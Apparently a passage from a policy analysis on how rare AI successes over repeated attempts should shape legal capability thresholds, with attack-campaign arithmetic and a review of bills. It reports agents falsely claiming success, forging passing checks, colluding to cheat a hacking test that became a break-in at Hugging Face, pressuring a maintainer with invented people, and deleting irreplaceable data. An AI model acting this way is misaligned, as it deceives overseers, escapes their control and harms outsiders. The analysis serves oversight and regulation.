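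The researchers tested the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that safety training should make a model refuse. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was an exception that supports the explanation. Attackers got it to comply with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts. It had no group of nearly impossible requests, and its coverage rose faster than any power law.

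A regulator cannot measure these tiny rates directly, since 100 runs are too few to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution of success rates across problems and used it to predict coverage. On artificial data where the true value of b was known, their error in estimating it was about a tenth of the standard method's. The estimate still depends on a guess about the shape of the distribution below the lowest rate the runs can detect.

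### Repeated attempts by agents

The 2024 experiments mostly used short problems, where 10,000 attempts are feasible. Recent studies of AI agents usually make three or four attempts per task. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, ran 13 models four times each on 618 everyday computer tasks, such as changing the password on a payment app. The agents attempted each task in a clean environment and again with up to four hazards added, including a message from someone else asking for a change the user does not want.

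*GameLogicBench* (2026) tested three coding models three times each on the logic of computer games. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) includes three runs of an ordinary agent, with no memory of earlier tasks, on 812 website tasks. The table compares results from all three sources with the results expected if success rates were equal (in brackets).

| Agent and source | Attempts | Average success | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
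|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, clean, from Lia and Dipta | 4 | 92.5% | 96% (over 99.9%) | 87% (73%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hazards, from Lia and Dipta | 4 | 29.5% | 44% (75%) | 17% (1%) |
| Qwen3.5 122B, clean, from Lia and Dipta | 4 | 33% | 65% (80%) | 8% (1%) |
| Kimi K3, from *GameLogicBench* | 3 | 35% | 51% (72%) | 15% (4%) |
| GLM-5.2, from *GameLogicBench* | 3 | 35% | 49% (72%) | 22% (4%) |
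| Agent without memory, from *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* | 3 | 55% | 65% (91%) | 43% (16%) |

In every row, the agent solved fewer tasks at least once, and more tasks on every attempt, than expected if all tasks had the same success rate. Success is concentrated on particular tasks, though not completely, so repetition helps less than the formula predicts.

Repetition also recovered very little of the success lost to the hazards. For 12 of the 13 models, four attempts with hazards solved fewer tasks than one attempt without them. A success rate measured without hazards may therefore poorly predict what many attempts achieve in other conditions.

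Models fail some tasks almost every time they try. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analysis, has 18 tasks labelled "divert". GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 solved none of them in three attempts, although each solved about half of the ordinary tasks at least once. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max solved 22.8% of about 3,000 scientific computing tasks on its first attempt and 27.9% at least once in three attempts. It solved no tasks in 20 of the 46 task families.

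Rare success can be spread more evenly across tasks, however. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4-Pro solved 11 of 34 hard planning and optimisation tasks at least once in three runs, but only one of them every time. If it solved each of the other ten just once, its average success rate was about 13%. With that same rate on every task, it would be expected to solve 34% of tasks at least once in three runs, close to the observed 32%. If it solved each of the ten twice, the same calculation would give 54%.

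Some evidence also suggests that failures are often lapses, not missing skills. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) had 12 models carry out aircraft emergency procedures three times each. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the required steps they left out in a failed run were steps they performed in at least one of the other two runs. This supports the claim that an agent can have all the abilities a task needs and still fail at it, though performing each step in at least one run is easier than performing them all in the same run.

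It is much harder to establish whether an unsolved task is impossible or merely difficult. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a small coding agent that failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. In eight more runs per task, modified versions of the agent solved 7 of the 83, with 10 successes in 664 runs. Ten successes spread at random over the 83 tasks would have fallen on nine or ten of them, so these were only slightly concentrated. The other 76 tasks may be beyond the agent, or they may have success rates of 1% or 2%, and 16 runs per task are too few to tell.

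### Consistent models and lucky ones

The choice of legal rule can reverse how models rank, because models differ in how their successes are spread across tasks and attempts. In one part of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of 25 banking tasks with eight attempts at each, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but solved none on all eight attempts. Claude Opus solved 17 at least once and six of those on all eight. A bank would prefer Opus, while someone who could discard the failures might prefer Gemini.

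*CWE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on repairing 250 security weaknesses, shows the same reversal among the newest models. GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, more than any other agent, and passed some but not all attempts on another 44. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four on 132 tasks and some on another 66, so it solved 79% of tasks at least once, compared with Astra's 73%. Even DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose single-attempt success rate was 6.6 points below Astra's, solved slightly more tasks than Astra at least once in four attempts.

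Trying several models can solve more tasks than repeating one. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each solved between 193 and 198 of the *CWE-bench* tasks at least once, and together they solved 226. An attacker may likewise try several models that each fall below a legal threshold when a regulator tests them individually.

### Recognising a success

Repeating a task helps little if no one can tell which attempt succeeded. When Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, going from 100 attempts per problem to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 83% to 98%. They also tried selecting an answer automatically, either by taking the most common one or by using another model to score them. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

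The verifier, whatever tells a successful attempt from a failed one, sets a limit that more attempts cannot raise. Suppose a share p of attempts succeeds, a share f fails but passes the check anyway, and the verifier accepts every real success. A user who keeps trying until something passes then gets a correct result with probability:

p / (p + f)

The share of accepted projects that are good does not depend on the number of attempts. If the system finishes 3% of its week-long projects, a user who wants 95% of accepted projects to be good needs a verifier that wrongly passes fewer than about one in 600 failed projects.

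In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on two sets of short programming problems. They accepted any program that passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran a much fuller set of hidden tests to see which programs worked. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. Even with unlimited computing for repeated attempts, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

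When accepting a faulty program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts were free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that first passes on a late attempt is more likely to be faulty. For weak models, the best number was sometimes zero, because the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded the reward for a right one.

An agent's own report cannot replace a verifier. Lia and Dipta looked at the final messages of failed runs. Averaged over 16 models, the agent claimed success in 81% of these messages in the clean environment and 88% with all the hazards. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 67% and 77%. If real successes were rare, a user who kept rerunning a task until the agent reported success would usually stop at a failure.

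Other models aren't very good at judging whether a run succeeded, either. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 84% of failed runs on software and computer-use tasks ended with a step that looked correct. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failed runs. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of them, but its published error rates imply that it also rejected more than half of the successful runs. At those rates, a buyer who used GPT-5.5 to sort the 100 projects in the licensing example would keep about 19, of which only one or two would be good.

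Better verifiers are possible. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on runs in which people had marked the mistakes. Using Scout to help choose among several runs raised success from 82% to 90% on a set of terminal tasks and from 76% to 78% on software repairs. But those agents already succeeded most of the time, and a verifier needs far fewer false passes to find one good run in 50 than to choose among runs that are mostly good.

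Some harms need no such judge. A stolen password either opens an account or doesn't, and an intruder who gains control of a computer can see that he has it. In these cases the target's response is the verifier, false passes are rare, and the attacker pays nothing to sort the failures. The $100 per project that might make a 3% success rate unattractive to an honest buyer disappears from the calculation. The verifier problem is thus a good reason to discount rare success in office work and a poor one in computer intrusion. (It matters again for a harmful design that someone has to build and test before learning whether it works.)

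### When attempts build on each other

The ceiling from the pass@k formula applies only if each attempt starts from scratch. An agent that keeps its partial progress can exceed it, as *Odysseys* (2026) shows with long web tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of 200 hard tasks within 100 steps, and 76.5% when the run could continue to 200 steps. Two separate 100-step runs, with the same total number of steps, would have completed at most 69%, even if every task had the same success rate. *Odysseys* estimates that the agent fails at least 14% of the tasks for reasons other than the step limit, so more steps alone would not have solved them all.

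The advantage of saving work grows with the number of stages. In the earlier example, the system completes each of five stages 40% of the time. If it has to start over after every failure, it needs an average of about 98 runs, or 161 stage attempts, to finish the project. If it can save its work after each stage and retry only the one that failed, it needs an average of 12.5 stage attempts. A system with a 1% success rate could therefore finish almost every time if it could save its work and make enough attempts.

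Saving progress only works if the system can check that a stage has succeeded. Otherwise it may save a mistake and build on it. In a network intrusion, gaining control of a machine shows that the last stage worked, and may give the attacker a place to resume unless the defenders notice. In a research project, an error in the first day's analysis may be mistaken for progress all week.

Learning from failure depends on feedback in the same way. According to Rahman and colleagues, software agents failed to notice their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet still solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests exposed the error. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because their environment gave them much less information about how to fix them. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in about one run in seven.

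*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* also gives reasons for caution about agents that carry lessons between tasks, because their results vary between runs and with task order. A person can sometimes do better by reading a failed run and correcting the instructions. This could turn a task that the agent never solves alone into one it solves often, but a person who knows what to correct probably needed less help from the agent.

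### Consequences for the four rules

If a system's successes are concentrated in certain projects, it may never finish some of the others, however many times it tries. This weakens the objection that a system just below a 50% or 80% cutoff could finish any week-long project after a few tries. But concentration creates another problem for a cutoff based on an average. If a system finishes the same 3% of week-long projects every time, and one of them is a dangerous attack, an attacker can rely on a system that the law treats as incapable. A legislature that wants a cutoff to cover misuse should apply it separately to named dangerous tasks.

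These results give more support to a rule that counts any demonstrated success. One success is evidence that the task is one the system can solve. Based on GPT-5's results, and again assuming a 50% success rate on the mixed tasks, a system that has succeeded once at a task has an 83% chance of succeeding on its next attempt at that task. The success is much weaker evidence about other tasks of the same length, so the rule is easier to defend for a specific dangerous task than for "week-long work" in general. Requiring repeated successes on different projects to guard against memorised answers could also exempt a system that is dependable on the one project that matters.

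For a budget rule, the regulator has to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, rather than calculate it from an average success rate. On SWE-bench Lite, the average rate would have predicted that 250 attempts would solve almost every task, but they solved only 56%. The test should also let the tester do what an attacker would do with the same money, including saving progress and switching models. The tester should check for success the way the attacker would, which for an intrusion means using the target's response. For harms that are hard to check, the budget has to cover the checking.

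The low end of the success curve is the hardest to interpret. System A succeeds on 9.8% of 400-hour tasks. If every task has a 9.8% success rate, the system needs 30 attempts for a 95% chance of finishing any given task. If it always finishes 9.8% of the tasks and never finishes the rest, repeated attempts won't help. Running many different tasks once each is the best way to estimate the curve, but it doesn't show how success rates vary between tasks, so a regulator would also have to repeat each one. Even for 40-hour projects, running 300 different tasks ten times each would cost about $2.6 million at the earlier estimate of $850 a run, and ten runs would usually show no success on a task with a 1% success rate.

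## What a failed attempt costs, and which harms need only one success

An attacker can run an AI system 300 times only if none of the first 299 failures prevents another try, and often one will. Defenders may notice the intrusion and fix the weakness it relied on. The attacker may lose something irreplaceable, such as a stolen password that the victim changes, or the company that serves the model may close the attacker's account. Let d be the probability that a failed attempt ends the campaign in any of these ways.

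Each attempt succeeds with probability p, fails and ends the campaign with probability d(1 − p), or fails harmlessly with probability (1 − d)(1 − p). After a harmless failure, the attacker is back at the start with the same chance of eventual success, S, as before. So:

S = p + (1 − d)(1 − p)S

which gives

S = p / (p + d(1 − p))

The table shows S for an attacker who has enough money to continue until the campaign succeeds or a failure ends it.

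| Success rate per attempt | Failures are free | 1% of failures end the campaign | 10% do | 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% | 18% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 67% |

When failures are free, a system that succeeds 1% of the time is as sure to succeed eventually as one that succeeds half the time. When one failure in ten ends the campaign, the 1% system has a 9% chance and the 50% system still has 91%. The relationship is simpler in odds:

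odds of eventual success = odds of success on one attempt ÷ d

A defender who doubles d therefore halves the attacker's odds, however good the model is.

Money also matters much less when failures have consequences. At a 1% success rate, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of success if no failure ends the campaign. If 10% of failures end it, the campaign lasts about nine attempts on average. An attacker who can afford 26 attempts then has 95% of the chance of success that an attacker with unlimited money would have.

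Real defenders may react more gradually than this. Suppose no failure ends the campaign, but each one leads defenders to tighten security, which cuts the next attempt's success rate by a tenth. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is just under 10%, about the same as when a tenth of failures end the campaign. The formula leaves out the possibility that the attacker learns from failures, which would raise the chance of success.

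### Many targets or one guarded target

How much a failed attack hurts the attacker depends on the choice of target. Irregular describes groups with limited money that attack many systems and do not mind which ones they breach, so a single failure does them little harm. Unlike most failed burglaries, a failed cyberattack can leave the target unchanged and the way in still open. Victims struggle to prove who was responsible, and defenders have to pick out the real threats from failed attempts and ordinary traffic.

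Irregular contrasts these groups with a skilled team, often working for a state, trying to break into one particular system. A failed attempt can have legal or political consequences, alert the defenders, or close the route permanently.

For an attacker with many targets, even alert defenders may not be enough. If the success rate is 1% and half of all failures close off the target concerned, each target has only a 2% chance of falling. But an attacker who works through 1,000 of them can expect to break into about 20. To stop that, a failure against one target has to hinder the attacker everywhere, for instance because the police make an arrest or the model's developer closes the account. If each failure shuts down the whole operation with probability c, the expected number of successes before that happens is:

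p / (c(1 − p))

An attacker who succeeds on 1% of attempts can expect about one success before being stopped if each attempt has a 1% chance of getting them stopped, and about ten if that chance is 0.1%. The chance may be very small for someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine, because they have no account to lose.

Guarded targets need a different measure because a failed attempt can alert defenders. The model that succeeded 4.16% of the time on Irregular's network challenge would have about a 30% chance of ever succeeding if one failure in ten led defenders to shut the attacker out. Spending more money would not raise that chance. A legislature that wants to protect thousands of ordinary businesses should assume that failures barely hinder an attacker. One concerned about a central bank's payment system could reasonably ask how likely a model is to succeed in its first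 few tries.

### Tests without defenders

Published success rates for hacking mostly come from tests in which failed attempts have no consequences. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks that had no active defenders and no penalties for actions that would have triggered security alerts. In July 2026, AISI said its networks still lacked both.

At Mythos Preview's April success rate of 30%, an attacker would have an 81% chance of eventual success if each failure had a 10% chance of leading defenders to end the campaign. If that chance were 50%, the attacker's chance would fall to 46%. Leaving defenders out of the test would therefore distort the results less for Mythos Preview than for a system that succeeds 1% of the time. But real defenders can also interrupt an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, which lowers the success rate per attempt. AISI concluded that it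 could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

Little evidence exists on how large d is in practice, and d probably varies a great deal between defenders. AISI also set AI agents to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, with the same alarms as the originals. One basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agents' activity, so d would be close to zero for an organisation that relied on it alone. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI agent defended a simulated network against an AI attacker. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the defender, the attacker took three times as long to break in, partly because the defender changed passwords and other credentials in advance. The study concluded that the quality of the defender's actions mattered, not just its presence. This delay does not end a campaign, but it makes each attempt more expensive and gives people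 longer to notice.

### From a single leak to months of hiding

Some harms are complete after one success. Once an intruder has copied a hospital's patient records, failing in later attempts does not undo the breach. For these harms S is the right measure, and a system with a 1% success rate can be dangerous if failed attempts do little to set the attacker back or if there are many targets.

Other harms require a chain of successes. An attacker who wants to take over a company's network usually has to move from one machine to the next, and a failure at any stage may expose the attack. The earlier five-stage project, in which each stage succeeds 40% of the time and a full run about 1%, shows how this risk builds up. If the attacker can keep each finished stage and retry only the one that failed, the chance of completing the attack is the chance of eventually completing one stage, raised to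 the fifth power.

| Failures that end the campaign | Chance of completing all five stages, starting again after each failure | Chance when the attacker keeps finished stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 51% | 93% |
| 10% | 9% | 50% |
| 50% | 2% | 6% |

Keeping partial progress helps an attacker most when defenders catch some failures but miss most of them. If defenders catch half, the attack will probably fail even if the attacker keeps partial progress.

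A high cutoff makes sense for harms that require sustained work, because the attacker cannot discard the failures. Suppose an agent has to stay hidden in a network for 90 days. If it has a 1% chance each day of making a mistake that exposes it, it has about a 40% chance of lasting the full period. If the daily chance is 10%, it lasts that long about once in 13,000 attempts.

### Automated AI research

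A developer might also use AI systems to speed up AI research, which could bring much more dangerous systems before anyone is ready for them. Whether a low success rate is enough to speed up research depends mainly on how easily someone can check the results.

Some results are easy to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the speed of training a small language model. A developer can use the score to check thousands of attempts and keep the best, so even one success in 1,000 may be worth having.

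Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents do without such a score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate computing credits. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

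Two rejections say very little about the success rate, which could still be as high as 78% by the usual 95% standard. The kind of failure is more informative. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent. They tested their ideas on small datasets that they had put together by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same faults came back. That looks more like a missing skill than bad luck, and another 100 attempts might well have produced another 100 rejections. (Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with some newer ones.)

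Suppose one attempt in 100 produced a publishable paper. If an expert needed two days to review each attempt, reviewing all 100 to find the good paper would take 200 days, and an expert could probably write a paper in that time.

Using AI reviewers would be cheaper. The agents in the experiment put their drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review and never got an acceptance, so the reviewers let no bad paper through. They also raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. But they had no good papers to judge, so they may reject everything, and a reviewer that does that can't find rare successes.

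Peer review is not a dependable check either. In experiments at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021, two committees assessed the same submissions. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer could submit many AI-written papers, announce the acceptances and keep quiet about the rest. A single accepted paper would therefore be rather weak evidence under a rule that counts any demonstrated success.

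Rahman and colleagues found that agents also sometimes fake their results by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. Agents did this most often in open-ended scientific tasks, where no automatic check would catch the fake.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours had involved at least one human intervention. A law about unsupervised work should not count tasks with human intervention as successes. People also set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

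Even these figures may make the agents look more reliable than they are. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether a task had succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain, which are presumably the hardest to check.

Unreliable agents can still be useful for research. OpenAI says its researchers are running more experiments, and that one team stopped holding help sessions for colleagues because so few came. It attributes this partly to agents that are good at fixing problems with its research software, where a researcher can quickly see whether the fix worked. Agents that rarely succeed may therefore speed up the parts of research that are easy to check. The rest then moves only as fast as people can judge it, and faster experiments give them more to judge.

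### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an AI safety organisation, and Greenblatt works for another, Redwood Research. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used a shared message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat on a hacking test. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this cheating, and about 700 of the agents joined it.

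The 700 agents shared what they found, so their attempts were not independent in the way pass@k assumes. One agent found a way to obtain files from Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of others were using it. With this kind of sharing, a success that only one in 1,000 agents would reach alone can become routine for the other 999. Failures were useful too, because some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the test's scoring worked. Each of these failures used up one agent's chance at the task but barely set back the group.

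Later the same month, agents in a British government test also targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

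The end of the incident is a real example of d. AISI stopped every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, including runs that had done nothing wrong, but the unauthorised activity had begun about three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI says that its general security monitoring picked up the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring built for the test could have caught it sooner.

These runs were not independent either, as some agents reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left behind. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and errors in some instructions made the task look impossible. AISI warns that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found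 similar problems in other developers' models in simulated versions of the incident, though Mythos 5 showed them most strongly.

Both incidents show how many agents can act at once and how far they can get before someone stops them, but neither gives the success rate of a single attempt at a long task. The 700 agents at Hugging Face were participants in a joint effort, not separate attempts at a task of known length. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent overstepped its limits, and the most serious of those attempts failed. It would therefore be a mistake to cite these figures as success rates of 58% and 8%.

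### Harm from failed runs

A failed attempt can do damage, but the arithmetic so far assumes that its only possible effect is that someone notices. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a chatbot's wrong answer, which the user can correct, with an agent deleting a record, sending a message or completing a payment, which may be impossible to undo.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models as agents on 201 everyday office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent made a change that the user had not authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. About half of those runs affected someone outside the organisation. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two models completed similar shares of their tasks.

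Many of the unauthorised changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent guessed when it should have asked a question. On the 156 tasks with clear instructions, agents overstepped in 4.1% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The published totals imply a rate of about 35% for the runs that failed. Presumably the unauthorised change was often the failure itself, as when an agent replied to the wrong email. The experiment measured whether the agent had permission, not how much harm it did, and many of the changes may have been trivial.

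Failures matter more when success is rare, simply because there are more of them. If h is the share of failed runs that do some damage, then a user who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds can expect:

damaging failures per success = h × (1 − p) / p

With h at 35%, a system that succeeds half the time causes about one damaging failure for every three successes, and a system that succeeds 1% of the time causes about 35 for every success. The office figure doesn't transfer directly to week-long projects, which give an agent far more chances to do damage, though a careful user might run them on an isolated computer. In either setting, a 1% success rate means 99 failures for every success.

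More serious damage was less common in the longer runs that Rahman and colleagues studied. They audited 2,518 runs in software, computer use and science and found 65 unsafe actions, most of them destructive operations on files or databases. None was necessary for the task, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Of the 65 actions, 75% were irreversible, or about two per 100 runs. The AI judges that helped with the audit often disagreed about what was unsafe, so the true number could be somewhat different.

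Some of this damage came from runs that passed. In one, an agent ran out of disk space while building software and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The deletion destroyed weeks of computation, but the test recorded a success because the software built correctly.

An honest user also has a d, because a failed run can destroy something that the next attempt needs. If that happened in 2% of failures, a company with a 1% success rate would have only about a one in three chance of ever finishing its project, even if it was willing to keep trying forever. The company could bring d close to zero by keeping backups. A criminal may not care if failures destroy other people's property.

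An agent that cannot complete its task may also look for ways around the obstacle and harm people who had nothing to do with it. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, attacking agents blocked by a successful defence attacked the computers running the simulation, and the researchers had to tell them explicitly to leave those computers alone. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more extreme methods. In both of the July incidents, the agents attacked outsiders while trying to pass a test. Those runs would be counted as failures or as cheating in the test's success rate. A developer could truthfully report that its system fails at 99% of week-long projects, and a regulator would still not know what the system did in the failed runs.

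## What present rules say about frequency of success, and how a new rule could be written

Legislators have mostly avoided the problem of success rates by regulating the computing power used to train a model. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that developers can estimate this number before training begins. They therefore know in advance whether a law will apply to them, but they cannot know a success rate until the model exists.

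Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for how dangerous it is. Better algorithms make computing power a less reliable proxy, because they produce capable models with less computing. A threshold based on success at long tasks would measure ability directly, though it still wouldn't measure danger.

### Definitions based on capability

Lawmakers who have written capabilities into a definition have not specified how often a model must show them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later repealed, covered models that exhibited "high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that could easily be modified to do so. "Level" could refer to how hard the tasks are or to how often the model completes them. A model that breaks into a well-defended network once in 500 attempts performs at a high level in the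 first sense but a very low level in the second. Companies never had to settle which meaning applied, because they reported under a temporary definition based on 10^26 training operations.

The version of California's SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to match, on common benchmarks, a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. Benchmark scores are usually averages, so occasional successes on very hard tasks would have made little difference to whether a model was covered. The final version, which Governor Newsom vetoed later that year, dropped this capability test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

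That final wording is still useful for drafting a budget rule because it specified whose computing prices count and on what date, using the average market rate for cloud services when training began. But it left the estimate to the developer, who under a budget rule would have a reason to overstate an attacker's costs. As computing gets cheaper, fewer models would meet a $100 million minimum for training, while more would fall below a budget rule's $10,000 maximum for each success.

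The EU's AI Act leaves more room for a success rate. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The European Commission can designate other models based on their capabilities, and it can add benchmarks and indicators as the technology changes. The Commission might therefore be able to adopt a time horizon at a specified success rate without new legislation.

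The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to a budget rule. Under the code, developers assessing misuse risks should match the effort that realistic misusers would put into drawing out a model's abilities. A developer whose likely attackers could make 1,000 attempts could hardly meet this standard by trying each task once, but the code does not set a number of attempts. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but each company can choose its own success rate or set none.

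None of these definitions contains a success rate or a task length in hours. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, the American bill S. 2938 defines artificial superintelligence partly by long-term autonomous operation. But "long-term" could mean a week or a year, and a system might operate for that long while failing at most of what it tries. The bill is more precise about failure in its definition of an adverse incident, which includes attempts. An AI system that tried to escape human control and failed would still have caused an incident.

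In Britain, Alex Sobel MP introduced a private member's bill in September 2026 that would ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes its definition, which covers a system that "can cause serious damage" to national security because of its capability to displace, circumvent or subvert human authorities. The damage must be serious, so the definition doesn't cover every system that ever evades an official. But in ordinary English, a system that has caused such damage once "can" cause it, so a court would have no reason to require a second success.

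### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the same month. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Landes reported in November, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and that both versions of the bill were still in committee.

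*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a ban that covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks. The words "easily be modified" could make a rare success legally relevant. A system that finishes a five-stage project 1% of the time might finish it almost every time if added software let it save its work after each stage. If adding that software counts as an easy modification, the ban depends on what a system achieves with a good setup and many attempts, much like a budget rule. If "modify" means changing the model itself, for instance by retraining it, the original success rate matters much more.

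The release the sponsors issued when they introduced the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, suggests a narrower ban than the one-page summary does. It omits the phrase about modification and refers to an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most" domains, while the summary uses "match or exceed" and "a broad range". A court would apply the bill's text rather than either description.

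Neither description explains how to compare a system with people when the system's results vary. Suppose a system solves 1% of the problems that defeat every human expert but often fails at problems that most experts can solve. It would exceed human performance in its best runs but not on average.

The ban's second branch covers systems with "sufficient capabilities" to disempower humanity. Nobody can run that task 300 times to measure a success rate, so a regulator would have to test the abilities it requires, such as hacking or persuasion, and judge how they might combine. A legislator might reasonably treat even a very low chance of success as sufficient, because a single success would be irreversible.

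Some lesser abilities would also lead to a ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these "superintelligence precursor characteristics" the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. If a single success counted, the deception criterion could cover far too many systems. Lia and Dipta found that computer-use agents claimed success in most of their failed runs. Many of those claims may have been mistakes, but if even one in 1,000 was a deliberate lie, a literal reading would ban nearly every capable agent. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so he presumably means more serious deception. The ban could, for example, cover only deception that helps a system evade its developer's control, and specify how often testers must see it.

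Precision matters even more because violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, and the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If a developer reads "capabilities" as what a system usually does and a prosecutor reads it as what the system has ever done, they could disagree about whether a test result is evidence of a crime. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, but other legislators may well copy its definitions.

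### What AI companies have used

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 included a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of 2-to-8-hour software tasks on their own. In one test for this checkpoint, models had to solve half of a set of the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, averaged over several runs. The checkpoint thus combined a task length with something close to a 50% cutoff. A model that reached it faced more testing and tighter security, not a ban.

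The policy's main threshold for AI research was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 compared its "high" level of AI self-improvement to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Neither description gave a percentage, but both implied a worker colleagues could depend on.

OpenAI described its highest level of hacking ability differently. A model would reach that level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. This definition leaves room for a low success rate. The difference makes sense because an assistant who fails at most jobs is a burden to a researcher, while an attacker can often discard failed attempts.

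### Limiting actions, or combinations of abilities

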